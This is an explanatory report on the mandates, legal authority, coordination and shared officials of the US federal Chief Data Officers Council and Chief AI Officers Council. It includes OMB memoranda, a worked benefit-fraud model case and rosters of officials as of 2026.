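# The US Federal Chief Data Officers Council and Chief AI Officers Council: mandates, shared officials and coordination

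## How the two councils came about and what authority they have now

The Chief Data Officers Council (CDO Council) and the Chief AI Officers Council (CAIO Council) are interagency committees of the United States government. Each brings together officials who hold the same post in different agencies to compare methods and agree on common practices. A Chief Data Officer (CDO) manages and governs an agency's data, while a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) promotes and governs its use of artificial intelligence. The two jobs are closely related because AI systems depend on data, and in some agencies one person holds both.

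Both councils work under the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management memoranda to federal agencies, cited by numbers such as M-25-21. Some OMB requirements apply only to "CFO Act agencies", the large departments and agencies, traditionally 24, listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act. The Chief Data Officers Council's web page *About CDOC* still includes the Agency for International Development in its list of these agencies, although the State Department absorbed most of the agency's remaining work in 2025.

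### The CDO Council: a statute that expired

Congress created the CDO Council, the older of the two, through the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which President Trump signed in January 2019. Title II of the act, the OPEN Government Data Act, required every agency to have a CDO and set up a council of all the CDOs. The council first met in January 2020 and had a charter by June of that year.

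Congress set no end date for the post of chief data officer, but it required the Chief Data Officers Council to terminate two years after Congress received a report on the council's efforts to strengthen the use of evidence. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had to submit that report. GAO did so on 15 December 2022, so the provisions establishing the council expired on 15 December 2024.

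Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 5109 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, on 19 September 2024 to prevent the council from losing its statutory basis. Six days later, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Peters chaired, approved the bill by seven votes to two. The committee's report, *Modernizing Data Practices to Improve Government Act* (2024), is dated 19 December, four days after the council lost that basis. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

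S. 5109 would have kept the council in statute for seven more years and given it a definite role in AI. The council would have had to:

- recommend data policies for agencies that adopt AI, and identify the data problems that stand in their way;
- recommend practices for synthetic data, meaning artificial data that share some statistical properties of the real data behind them;
- take in one representative of the CAIOs and one of the Chief Privacy Officers as ex officio members, that is, members who sit on behalf of another group of officials.

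The bill would have required OMB to publish a yearly list of all CDOs, with any other roles they hold and their responsibilities for data and AI. Anyone could then have counted how many CDOs were also CAIOs. The bill authorized no new money, and agencies would have been free to ignore the council's recommendations.

Arguing for the bill, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs warned that without the CDO Council the government would lose its main body for managing data across agencies. It also said a GAO review had found that the council succeeded in each of its core statutory missions. The footnote for that finding cites a December 2023 GAO report on how agencies were implementing AI requirements, which is an odd source for a finding about the CDO Council. The citation may be a mistake, but as it stands it gives the claim little support.

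On 15 January 2025, a month after the council's statutory mandate expired and five days before the Biden administration left office, OMB director Shalanda Young re-established the council by issuing M-25-06, *Re-establishing the Chief Data Officer Council* (2025). The memorandum relies on the director's general statutory authority to oversee how agencies use information resources. It keeps the five functions from the lapsed law, which include setting government-wide best practices for data and promoting data-sharing agreements between agencies. It also keeps the old membership and leadership structure. The members are all agency CDOs, two OMB administrators or their designees, and an ex officio member representing the Chief Information Officers and evaluation officers, and OMB designates the chair.

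The re-established council is close to the original, with two differences. The statute provided for the council to end, while OMB's M-25-06 does not. The statute also required the council to report on its work and GAO to evaluate it, while the memorandum calls only for an implementation plan, addressed to the OMB director. When the statute lapsed, Congress lost its formal means of following the council's work.

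The Chief Data Officers Council's web page slightly overstates the council's legal position by describing it as established by the Evidence Act and "extended" by M-25-06. A memorandum cannot extend a statute, and this one was issued a month after the statutory provisions had expired. Still, the page is good evidence that the second Trump administration did not change the arrangement. The council updated its charter in September 2025 and still named M-25-06 as its authority in July 2026.

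### The CAIO Council: an executive order and two memoranda

The CAIO Council has never been established by statute. Its distant precursor is Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order required each agency to name a responsible official for AI and inventory its AI uses, but it did not create a council for those officials.

In October 2023, Section 10.1 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed OMB to convene and chair an interagency council on agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems. It also directed OMB to issue guidance requiring every agency to designate a chief AI officer (CAIO). OMB began convening the council in December 2023 and issued the guidance, M-24-10, in March 2024. By that July, at least 57 agencies had appointed CAIOs, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal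 AI policy*.

While agencies were filling these posts, Representatives Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, introduced H.R. 8756 on 14 June 2024. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2024), would have written both the council and the CAIO post into law. OMB would have had 90 days to establish the council, with the OMB director as chair, and agencies would have had 45 days to designate their CAIOs. At CFO Act agencies, the CAIO would have had to rank above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale.

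The council proposed in H.R. 8756 would also have had a stronger oversight role than the existing one. Its duties included reviewing AI systems already in use for potential harm and recommending limits on what agencies should build or buy. Each agency would also have had to tell the relevant congressional committees what other responsibilities its CAIO held. Like S. 5109, the bill lapsed at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced.

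President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the presidential instruction behind the Chief AI Officers Council, though M-24-10 remained in effect. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise the memorandum. OMB replaced it outright on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

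Both the CAIO post and the council survived the change of administration. OMB's M-25-21 gave every agency 60 days to retain or designate a CAIO, and gave OMB 90 days, until 2 July 2025, to convene a CAIO Council. OMB described the council as "the primary interagency body" for coordinating AI adoption. Its members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies, representatives of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and other agencies that the chair adds. The council ends five years after the memorandum's date, on 3 April 2030, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. OMB cited Trump's 2020 order in place of the revoked Biden order, and one of the council's tasks is to advance the AI principles associated with the 2020 order.

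Three other terms from M-25-21 come up often in both councils' work. Each CFO Act agency must convene an AI Governance Board, a committee of senior officials that governs the agency's use of AI, with the CAIO as vice-chair. An AI use case inventory is an agency's list of its uses of AI, which it must update at least yearly and publish, with some exceptions. "High-impact AI" is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

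In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended formalizing the CAIO Council as the main venue for coordinating AI adoption across agencies. This is a little puzzling, because M-25-21 had already given the council that role, and the deadline for convening it had passed three weeks earlier. Either OMB had not yet done much with the council, or the White House wanted something more official than a committee based on a memorandum. The plan only made recommendations, so it did not change the council's legal status. By July 2026 the council was operating under its own public description, *About CAIOC*, which lists the Federal Chief Information Officer, the OMB official who oversees technology policy across the government, as its chair.

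### What the posts and councils rest on

Congress created the Chief Data Officers Council and the White House created the Chief AI Officers Council, but both councils now rest on the same kind of authority. The posts of chief data officer and chief AI officer still rest on different kinds.

| | Legal basis | Stated end | What could abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO post | Evidence Act | None | An act of Congress |
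| CDO Council | M-25-06 | None | A new OMB memorandum |
| CAIO post | M-25-21 | None | A new OMB memorandum |
| CAIO Council | M-25-21 | 3 April 2030, unless the OMB director decides otherwise | A new OMB memorandum, or the sunset |

Legally, a memorandum is very easy to rescind, so an OMB director could abolish both councils within a day without asking Congress. The White House list of OMB memoranda for early 2025 includes one, on a pause in federal grants and loans, that OMB rescinded after two days, and another that it rescinded after eleven. M-24-10 lasted barely a year.

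Both councils have survived a change of president, and the CAIO Council did so even though the incoming president had revoked the order that created it. Brookings treated M-25-21 as a case of continuity because it kept the CAIOs, their council and the agency governance boards. But that was only one transition, and the incoming president had himself signed both the Evidence Act and the 2020 order on AI. The transition shows that these bodies suited two administrations, but it is little evidence of what a hostile one would do.

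The CAIO post is also more closely tied to statute than it appears in the table. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and the Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to keep AI use case inventories. If OMB dropped the CAIO post, agencies would still have to compile a public inventory. M-25-21 also requires agencies to file compliance plans every two years until 2036, about six years after the council is due to end. Much of the CAIO's work has a basis in law, but the post itself rests only on the memorandum, whereas the CDO post is statutory and no OMB director can abolish it.

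### Changes up to December 2026

OMB does not seem to have replaced M-25-21. In early July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda went up to M-26-15, dated 24 June, and included no successor. It did include another AI memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, on "unbiased AI principles", which applies alongside M-25-21.

Greg Barbaccia, the Federal Chief Information Officer and chair of the CAIO Council, planned to leave at the end of August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). His departure does not change the council's authority, because M-25-21 assigns the chair to the OMB director or a senior OMB official the director designates.

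On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory material. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term, so federal law still covers the same range of technology, and earlier documents keep their wording until someone amends them. Those documents include M-25-21, so the Chief AI Officer and the Chief AI Officers Council keep their old names on paper, and neither appears to have taken a new one so far.

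Individual agencies may go further. A State Department cable applied the "super intelligence" wording to official titles as well as emails and speeches, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, so the title of that department's CAIO could eventually change. Usage elsewhere is mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same government web pages in early December, including an Energy Department announcement in which six of the 12 science projects listed had "AI" in their names.

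The Pentagon has made the most visible change. On 13 November 2026 it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name drops "Digital", but the office still supports the department's War Data Platform, and the department promised that existing programs would continue without interruption. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts wanted the renamed office to give the public the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

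## What the governing documents assign to each council and how they coordinate

### The councils' functions

The five functions that OMB kept for the CDO Council in M-25-06 are to:

- set government-wide best practices for using, protecting, sharing and producing data;
- encourage data-sharing agreements between agencies;
- find ways for agencies to produce better evidence for policymaking;
- consult the public and private users of government data about access to it;
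- identify and evaluate new technology for collecting and using data.

In M-25-21, OMB gave the CAIO Council a shorter list of duties. The council coordinates how agencies develop and use AI in their programs and operations, and helps them comply with the memorandum and other rules. It also develops shared templates, formats, technical resources and examples of good AI use.

Only the CDO Council must consult the public, and only the CAIO Council must help agencies comply with OMB's rules. Their work overlaps most in the CDO Council's fifth function, because much of the new technology for using data is AI. If the CDO Council evaluated an AI tool that finds errors in agency records, the CAIO Council might well want to offer agencies the same tool. Neither mandate lets its council give agencies orders.

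The CAIO Council is closer to OMB because an OMB official chairs it, while the CDO Council's chair is one of its own members. Under the *Federal Chief Data Officers (CDO) Council Charter* (2025), members vote every two years to recommend a chair, and the OMB director decides. Kirsten Dalboe, who signed the charter as chair, is the CDO of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an agency too small to have a guaranteed place on the CAIO Council.

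### The officers' duties

Section 3520 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code gives each CDO 14 functions, none of which mentions AI. The broadest is "lifecycle data management", the care of data from creation to disposal. The CDO also standardizes data formats, manages data sharing and publication, works with the Chief Information Officer (CIO) to remove technical barriers to access, and ensures that the agency uses its data as much as is practicable.

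OMB gives the CAIO ten duties in section 3 of M-25-21. The CAIO advises the agency head on AI, promotes its adoption, maintains the AI use case inventory and oversees compliance with the rules on AI risk. The CAIO also advises on staffing and investment, and represents the agency on AI councils. In addition, the CAIO must ensure that the agency properly inventories, shares and releases the data it used to develop and test AI, a duty that directly overlaps with the CDO's work.

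The two posts also differ in their qualifications and reporting duties. The statute requires the CDO to be a nonpolitical employee with demonstrated training and experience in data management. OMB wants the CAIO to have significant expertise in AI and does not rule out political appointees. An agency whose CAIO is a political appointee therefore cannot make that person its CDO. The CDO must report to two congressional committees every year, while most of the CAIO's reporting goes to OMB.

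M-25-21's general rule for overlaps is that all officials keep the authorities and responsibilities they have under other laws and policies. The CAIO's duties therefore add to the CDO's without reducing them, and both officials remain responsible for any duty they share.

### A worked case: flagging suspect benefit claims

Suppose a large agency builds its own model to flag suspect benefit claims. Its staff train the model on several years of past claims, which they have labeled genuine or fraudulent. M-25-21 applies because the agency is a CFO Act agency and the model is not part of a national security system.

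#### Data inventory

44 U.S.C. 3511, *Data inventory and Federal data catalogue*, requires the agency head to keep an inventory of all the agency's data assets and add each new one within 90 days. The CDO carries out this duty. The past claims should already be in the inventory, but the labeled set is arguably a new asset and would need its own entry listing its variables, owner and location. OMB says data used to develop AI "may" count as a data asset, so someone has to decide whether this set does. The CAIO must also ensure that the agency inventories such data properly, so both officers are responsible.

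#### Data quality

The CDO is responsible for the general quality of the claims data, including consistent formats and good management practice. But well-kept data can still be unsuitable for a particular model. If investigators in past years looked mainly at one type of claim, the labels will reflect where they looked as well as where the fraud was. M-25-21 requires the agency to assess whether the data suit the model's purpose, and the CAIO oversees compliance. OMB does not specify who makes the assessment. The CDO's staff probably know the most about how the agency collected the data, while the model's developers know what they need the data for.

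#### AI use case inventory

The CAIO is responsible for listing the model in the AI use case inventory, and the CDO has no assigned role in that listing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) provides for consolidated reporting on certain widely used commercial AI. A model that an agency built for its own claims would not qualify and would need an individual entry. The CAIO manages that entry, and the CDO manages a separate one for the data.

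#### High-impact determination

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it to detect fraudulent use of government services and its output is a principal basis for a decision or action. A model clearly qualifies if its flags automatically stop payments. If a flag only moves a claim up a queue, and an investigator then examines the claim from scratch, the benefits office could argue that the flag is not a principal basis for any decision or action. However, AI can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision.

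An "appropriate agency official" may determine that the model is not high-impact, but must notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO sets up the process for such determinations, tracks them and can reverse this one at any time. The CDO again has no assigned role.

#### Impact assessment

If the model is high-impact, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the model's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the model then comments on the assessment, so a data specialist who helped label the claims could not be the reviewer. Finally, an official signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give that task to the person accountable for the results of the AI use, probably a manager in the benefits program in this case.

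The CAIO therefore runs the process but does not necessarily write the assessment or accept the risk. Only the CAIO can waive a required safeguard for a particular system, and only after a written risk assessment. The CDO would contribute the section on data, which must also indicate whether the agency will publish the data.

#### Release of data and code

Both officers are responsible again at this step, and the CDO manages the publication of data. The claims themselves would probably stay private, because the statutory criteria for withholding a dataset include the risk that people could identify individuals by combining it with other information. The public inventory would normally still describe the dataset, unless the description itself was exempt from disclosure.

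The CAIO must ensure that the agency shares and releases the model's code as M-25-21 requires. Agencies must generally share custom-built AI code, including the model itself, with other agencies and publish it where practicable. One of the exceptions covers releases that would put an agency's programs at risk. It would probably apply to a fraud model, because publishing the model could show applicants how to avoid a flag.

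Sharing the model with another agency is harder, because a model can sometimes reveal details of the data used to build it. OMB tells agencies to assess this risk and not to assume it equals the risk of releasing the data, but it does not assign this task to either officer. The CDO knows how sensitive the claims are and the CAIO's staff should know how much a model can leak, so an agency would need both for the assessment.

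### How M-24-10 drew the line, and what M-25-21 changed

M-24-10, OMB's previous memorandum on AI, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (Young, 2024), separated the two fields more explicitly. It required that a primary role of the CAIO at CFO Act agencies be the agency's use of AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general". A CDO could still take the post, as the next sentence expressly allowed, but AI had to be a main part of the job and not a minor addition to a data or IT portfolio.

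M-24-10 was less strict about committees and let agencies use an existing body as their AI Governance Board. Footnote 17 gave the data governance bodies set up under the Evidence Act as an example. Like any AI board, the existing body had to have the deputy secretary as chair, the CAIO as vice-chair, and members from fields such as privacy, civil rights and procurement. A data board chaired by the CDO would have needed a new chair and probably many new members.

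OMB kept much of this in M-25-21 but removed both the contrast with data and IT and the footnote.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CAIO's focus at CFO Act agencies | A primary role must be AI, as distinct from data or IT in general | No such requirement |
| Can the CDO also be CAIO? | Yes, with significant AI expertise | Yes, with significant AI expertise |
| Can an existing body serve as the AI Governance Board? | Yes, for example a data governance body | Yes, with no example |
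| Data officials on the board | Required | Required |
| Full board meetings | At least twice a year | No set frequency |
| Officials who work with the CAIO on releasing data and code | CIO, CDO and other relevant officials | "Relevant officials" |
| Who can decide that a presumed high-impact use is not one | The CAIO, who cannot delegate the decision | An appropriate official, who notifies the CAIO |
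| Who coordinates on data interoperability | Agencies | CAIOs and CDOs |

M-24-10 used the terms "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" for the uses that M-25-21 calls high-impact.

Removing the contrast with data and IT affects who becomes CAIO more than what the CAIO does. All ten of the CAIO's duties still concern AI, but an agency can now more easily give them to someone who works mostly on data or IT. Losing footnote 17 probably matters less, because a data governance body still counts as an existing body.

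M-25-21 is also inconsistent about the CDO. OMB no longer names the CDO as a partner in releasing data and code, but it added CDOs to the passage on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use the same data. These edits do not appear to reflect a deliberate change in the CDO's role.

Under the new memorandum, CAIOs still oversee compliance, track high-impact uses and grant waivers, but they lost the exclusive power to decide that a presumed high-impact use is not one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum is therefore only partly accurate in saying that CAIOs would now be "change agents and AI advocates" and would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy".

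OMB also narrowed the CAIO Council's tasks. Young had wanted the council to share lessons on responding to AI incidents that may have harmed someone, and on involving affected communities in AI projects. M-25-21 drops both tasks but keeps the work on templates, technical resources and exemplary uses.

### Formal links between the councils

The firmest link between the two councils is in M-25-06, where OMB requires the CDO Council to "engage and coordinate" with the CAIO Council and five others, which cover CIOs, evaluation, freedom of information, privacy and statistics. OMB also committed to helping the councils coordinate, but it did not require joint meetings or products.

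The CAIO Council has no equivalent duty. OMB did not mention the CDO Council in M-25-21. It encouraged individual CAIOs and CDOs to coordinate, within their agencies and across the government, on criteria for data interoperability and standard data formats, but did not require them to.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to giving the CAIO Council a matching duty. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the plan recommended that agencies work through the CAIO Council to "initiate strategic coordination and collaboration" with other councils. The plan named the CDO Council, the President's Management Council and the councils for CIOs, statistics, human capital and privacy. MeriTalk asked OMB about the CAIO Council's status at the time and got no answer.

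The CDO Council's charter of 30 September 2025 provides for an ex officio member to represent all CAIOs. The executive committee approves ex officio members on the advice of the relevant council's chair, which here would be the chair of the CAIO Council. The CAIOs' representative can contribute to projects and working groups but cannot vote. Representatives of six other groups, including privacy officials, have the same status. The lapsed bill S. 5109 would have required the seats for CAIOs and privacy officials. The charter also makes the CDO Council's chair responsible for liaison with other councils, either personally or through another member.

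CDOs do not appear to have a matching seat on the CAIO Council. The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists 21 agencies and no representative of the CDOs. According to the page, the chair can designate ex officio members, and so could add one without a new memorandum. A CDO who is also an agency's CAIO can already sit on the council, but would attend as the CAIO and not on behalf of other CDOs.

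The list of 21 may be incomplete. M-25-21 makes the CAIO of every CFO Act agency a member, but the list omits the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration. Social Security's omission is striking because the agency is one of the government's largest payers of benefits, and so among the most likely to face the case described above.

### Coordination on record

The clearest public example of contact between the two groups is a panel at the CDO Council's first symposium, on 21 November 2024. The 45-minute session was titled "Synergistic Relationship between CAIOs and CDOs" (CDO Council, 2024). The speakers included Matthew Graviss of the State Department and Chandra Donelson of the Space Force, who each held both posts. According to the program, the panelists had "successfully led both roles" at their agencies. The panel was therefore mainly about combining the two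 jobs, rather than cooperation between separate offices. The program does not name the CAIO Council as a co-host.

Since then the CDO Council has moved further into AI. At the time of the symposium it had four working groups, on the business of data, data culture, data inventories and data sharing. It now lists three, and two of them have AI in their remit. The Data-Driven Government group promotes "AI-ready data" (roughly, data that AI systems can readily use) and wants agencies to share more of it. The Customer Experience group works to improve public services by connecting government data to AI responsibly. Both subjects are close to the CAIO Council's work, but the groups' descriptions do not mention that council.

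The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council's public description does not mention CDOs or joint work. The Federal Executive Councils' *News & Events* page, on the website the councils share, includes an announcement of DCAT-US 3.0, a new version of the federal standard for describing datasets in catalogs. M-25-21 encourages CAIOs and CDOs to work together on common formats like this one, but the announcement is labeled only as the CDO Council's.

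None of these pages records a joint meeting of the two councils or any joint guidance. This is only weak evidence that they do not cooperate, because a liaison or an ex officio member can do useful work in meetings that have no public record, and some older records may no longer be online. A notice on the CDO Council's *Council Members* page said that the council's old website would close on 30 March 2026 and that only its "core content" would move to the shared one.

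## Who holds the posts, and how often one person holds both

An official who is both CDO and CAIO connects the two councils even if they never hold a joint meeting. Outsiders have difficulty counting these officials because the CAIO Council's membership page names only its chair, and the agency websites, directories and LinkedIn profiles they must use instead go out of date quickly. OMB should have a current list of CAIOs, since agencies must tell it within 30 days when a CAIO changes or the post falls vacant.

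### Who may hold both posts

M-25-21, like the earlier M-24-10, lets a CDO with significant AI expertise become CAIO, and lists the CIO and Chief Technology Officer (CTO) as other options. M-25-21 does not define that expertise.

Section 3520 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the CDO to be nonpolitical, so a political appointee cannot be both CDO and CAIO. The section does not prevent a political appointee from being both CIO and CAIO, so an administration that wants its own appointee in charge of AI has some reason to choose the CIO. Rosters seldom record whether an appointment is political, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

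A CDO may also be too junior to serve as CAIO. At CFO Act agencies the CAIO must be in the Senior Executive Service or at an equivalent level, while section 3520 sets no grade for CDOs. If such an agency's CDO ranks lower, it would have to promote that person or choose someone else as CAIO. Smaller agencies have more freedom, since M-25-21 lowered their minimum grade for a CAIO from GS-15 to GS-14.

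### Counts from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 an OMB spokesperson said that all 24 CFO Act agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named CAIOs, according to Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024). The most thorough study of these officials is Wang, Suzgun and colleagues' *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. The researchers searched public sources on 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024 and found 80 named CAIOs, including those of all 24 CFO Act agencies.

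Of those 80 CAIOs, 71 (89%) also held another official post. About 29% (roughly 23 people) were also CIOs, and 15% (roughly 12) were also CDOs.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not find a CAIO's name for 186 agencies. Many of these are bureaus inside larger departments, and it was not entirely clear whether each bureau needed its own CAIO. Among agencies that are not part of a larger one, 76% had disclosed a name. The 89% figure counts any other executive or administrative role, so it covers far more than data and IT posts.

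Wang and colleagues also interviewed CAIOs, some of whom defended dual-hatting as practical when deadlines were tight and money was short. Excluding the Defense Department, whose request was much larger, agencies that requested funds for a CAIO's office asked for $270,000 on average, enough for only a small office. CAIOs at large agencies saw more benefit in a full-time post, partly because answering questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press took so much time.

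*Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, a later GovCIO Media & Research review updated in July 2026, found that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments had some overlap among their top technology posts, which included CTOs and chief information security officers. This figure covers any overlap among those posts, not just people who are both CDO and CAIO. Of the ten departments the review gives examples from, only Agriculture and State combine the CDO and CAIO posts. Four others had a CIO who was also CAIO. Some of the remaining examples have little to do with AI, such as the Justice Department's information security chief, who also directs its cybersecurity staff.

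In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a Brookings study, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) compared 17 Biden-era members of the CAIO Council with nine Trump-era members, using names from Leadership Connect, a directory of officials. They concluded that the Biden-era members came from a wider range of backgrounds, while the Trump-era members came more from cybersecurity and operations. They did not report how many members were also CDOs.

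The membership data look unreliable. They include two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, although other people served as the State Department's CAIO under both. They also list only nine Trump-era members, while the council's own page lists 21 agencies. The nine include Jonathan Mayer, who left the Justice Department in early 2025, and Christopher Alvares, who became the Agriculture Department's CAIO in 2023.

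In the study, 89% of the Trump-era members came from a previous job in government, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. But Denford and colleagues classified Biden-era members by their last role before joining the council and Trump-era members by their current role, and this difference alone could produce much of the gap. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Stanford white paper, which found that only one of the 80 CAIOs in 2024 had come from outside government. The exception was the CAIO at the Justice Department, a post held by Mayer, whom the Brookings study counts among the Trump-era members.

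### Matching the two councils' lists

The councils' pages do not show how often one person holds both posts either. In late July 2026, the CAIO Council's page listed 21 agencies but named only one person, its chair, Greg Barbaccia. In early August, the CDO Council's page named dozens of CDOs but included only eight of those 21 agencies. No one was named on both pages.

The eight are Agriculture, Energy, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Labor, Treasury, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Science Foundation. The page is almost certainly incomplete, because the law requires every agency to have a CDO. In March 2026, the CDO Council's older list included all 21, with the posts at the Justice Department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) marked vacant.

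Identifying officials who hold both posts requires comparing the names of CDOs with a separate roster of CAIOs. The most recent CAIO roster is GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026. The table below combines that roster with the CDO Council's lists and, for Veterans Affairs and the Treasury, GovCIO's July review.

| The CAIO's other post | Agencies on the CAIO Council's page | Number |
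|---|---|---|
| CDO, or a merged data and AI post | Agriculture, State, Transportation, General Services Administration, NASA, National Science Foundation | 6 |
| CIO | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Labor | 3 |
| CTO or deputy CTO | Education, Veterans Affairs, EPA | 3 |
| Another arrangement | Treasury, War | 2 |
| CAIO unclear, or agency not covered | Energy, Homeland Security, HUD, Interior, Justice, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, OPM | 7 |

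One person therefore held both posts at six of the 21 agencies (29%), or six of the 14 whose CAIO can be identified. The 29% is close to the 30% in a recent survey of CDOs, but that survey covered a different group and few people answered it. The table also does not prove that the combination has become more common since the Stanford count, because that count included many smaller agencies.

Two of the six are less certain than the rest. Michael Hauck of the National Science Foundation is only "reportedly" its acting CAIO, and the evidence that Zach Whitman is CDO at the General Services Administration dates from March. The count of CIOs who are also CAIOs is probably too low, because the CIOs of HUD and Homeland Security held both posts until they left in 2026.

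### How agencies divide the work

Christopher Alvares, who is both CDO and CAIO at the Agriculture Department, is the clearest case of one person holding two separate posts. The CDO Council's *Council Leadership* page listed him as an executive committee member in March 2026, and by August he was the council's vice chair. As the CAIO of a CFO Act agency, he is also entitled to a seat on the CAIO Council. Such overlap can be easy to miss when a document gives only one of a person's titles. The CDO Council's *CDO Symposium Program Book* for November 2024 listed Alvares only as CDO, although he had been CAIO since 2023.

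The State Department has merged the two posts into one. Amy Ritualo is its acting chief data and AI officer, and an archived description of the department's CAIO position is mostly about making data accessible and usable. Ritualo is also the department's statistical official, responsible for advising on statistical policy and methods. Section 3520 requires a CDO to consult that official on managing data assets, but at State Ritualo holds both roles. Transportation and NASA have merged the posts too, and NASA already uses the administration's new vocabulary in its title for the merged post, "chief data and super intelligence officer".

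The Defense Department, by contrast, has separated the two roles. Its chief digital and AI officer used to fill the CDO's place on the CDO Council, but on 6 March 2026 the department announced Gavin Kliger as a separate CDO, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026). Cameron Stanley is the chief digital and AI officer.

The two jobs still overlap, even though the titles have been split. DefenseScoop described Kliger's job as mainly about AI, including the department's AI adoption strategy and its dealings with leading AI laboratories. His official biography, the Department of War's *Gavin Kliger*, lists data architecture first but also includes responsibility for the department's "pace-setting" AI projects. A roster would show two officials with two jobs, but not how much of the CDO's job is AI.

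The Labor Department gave the AI post to its CIO, Mangala Kuppa, who had been deputy CAIO. The department's CDO, Brandon Brown, co-chairs the CDO Council's working group on data-driven government, one of the two groups with AI in their remit. Labor has a different person on each council, and they presumably need to talk about AI-ready data. HUD divided the posts the same way when Eric Sidle was both CIO and CAIO.

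The EPA gives the three jobs to different people. In the autumn of 2026, Carter Farmer was its CIO, Niki Maslin its CAIO and Richard Allen its CDO. Maslin was also chief technology officer.

### When the holder leaves

Sometimes both posts pass to the same successor. Matthew Graviss left the State Department in January 2025, and Ritualo, who had been deputy CDO, took over both of his roles. She still held both in an acting capacity in October 2026. At Health and Human Services, David Hong replaced Clark Minor as acting CIO and acting head of AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which is not listed on the CAIO Council's page, added a job to the combined role when Marco Peraza succeeded Mark Gray as head of AI in 2026. Peraza is also acting CIO and CDO.

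At other agencies, it is unclear who is now CAIO. Sidle left HUD to become CIO of the Interior Department, and in October HUD formally promoted David Julian, its assistant CIO since July 2025, to replace him (Bracken, 2026, *HUD officially elevates former EV engineer David Julian to CIO*). GovCIO Media & Research could not establish whether Julian had also become CAIO. HUD also changed its CDO between March and August, so within a year it had a new CIO, a new CDO and no publicly identifiable CAIO. Antoine McCord, Homeland Security's CIO and CAIO, left in August, and it is unclear whether the acting CIO, Kyle Schutt, took on both roles.

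The risk is greatest for an agency that depends on one person for both councils. Taka Ariga was CAIO, CDO and director of enterprise data and AI at OPM before he left government. In March 2026 OPM had no CDO. Its 2025 compliance plan names Perryn Ashmore as acting CAIO, but his LinkedIn page lists a different job. The Social Security Administration, which the CAIO Council's page omits, also had no CDO in March. The official who had led technology, customer data and AI there announced his departure in October.

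OMB had a similar gap in its leadership. The Federal CIO, who chairs the CAIO Council, also heads the OMB office that has a seat on the CDO Council, and can take that seat or send someone else. The deputy federal CIO, Drew Myklegard, filled it in March, but by August it was vacant. Barbaccia, whom an OMB spokesperson described to DiMolfetta as both Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer, left at the end of that month. Will and Alder (2026) report in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* that the White House chose the EPA's Farmer to succeed him. OMB may therefore have had nobody in either position for at least part of September.

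### What a shared official can and cannot do

Ariga told GovCIO Media & Research that holding several posts had made decisions faster and accountability clearer, but that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". An official who holds both posts can take a data problem from one council to the other without arranging a meeting, but may be too busy to attend either. A list of names does not show which of these is happening, or how well separate officials work together. Kuppa and Brown at Labor, for example, might discuss AI every day.

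## What chief data officers report, and whether AI governance belongs in data offices

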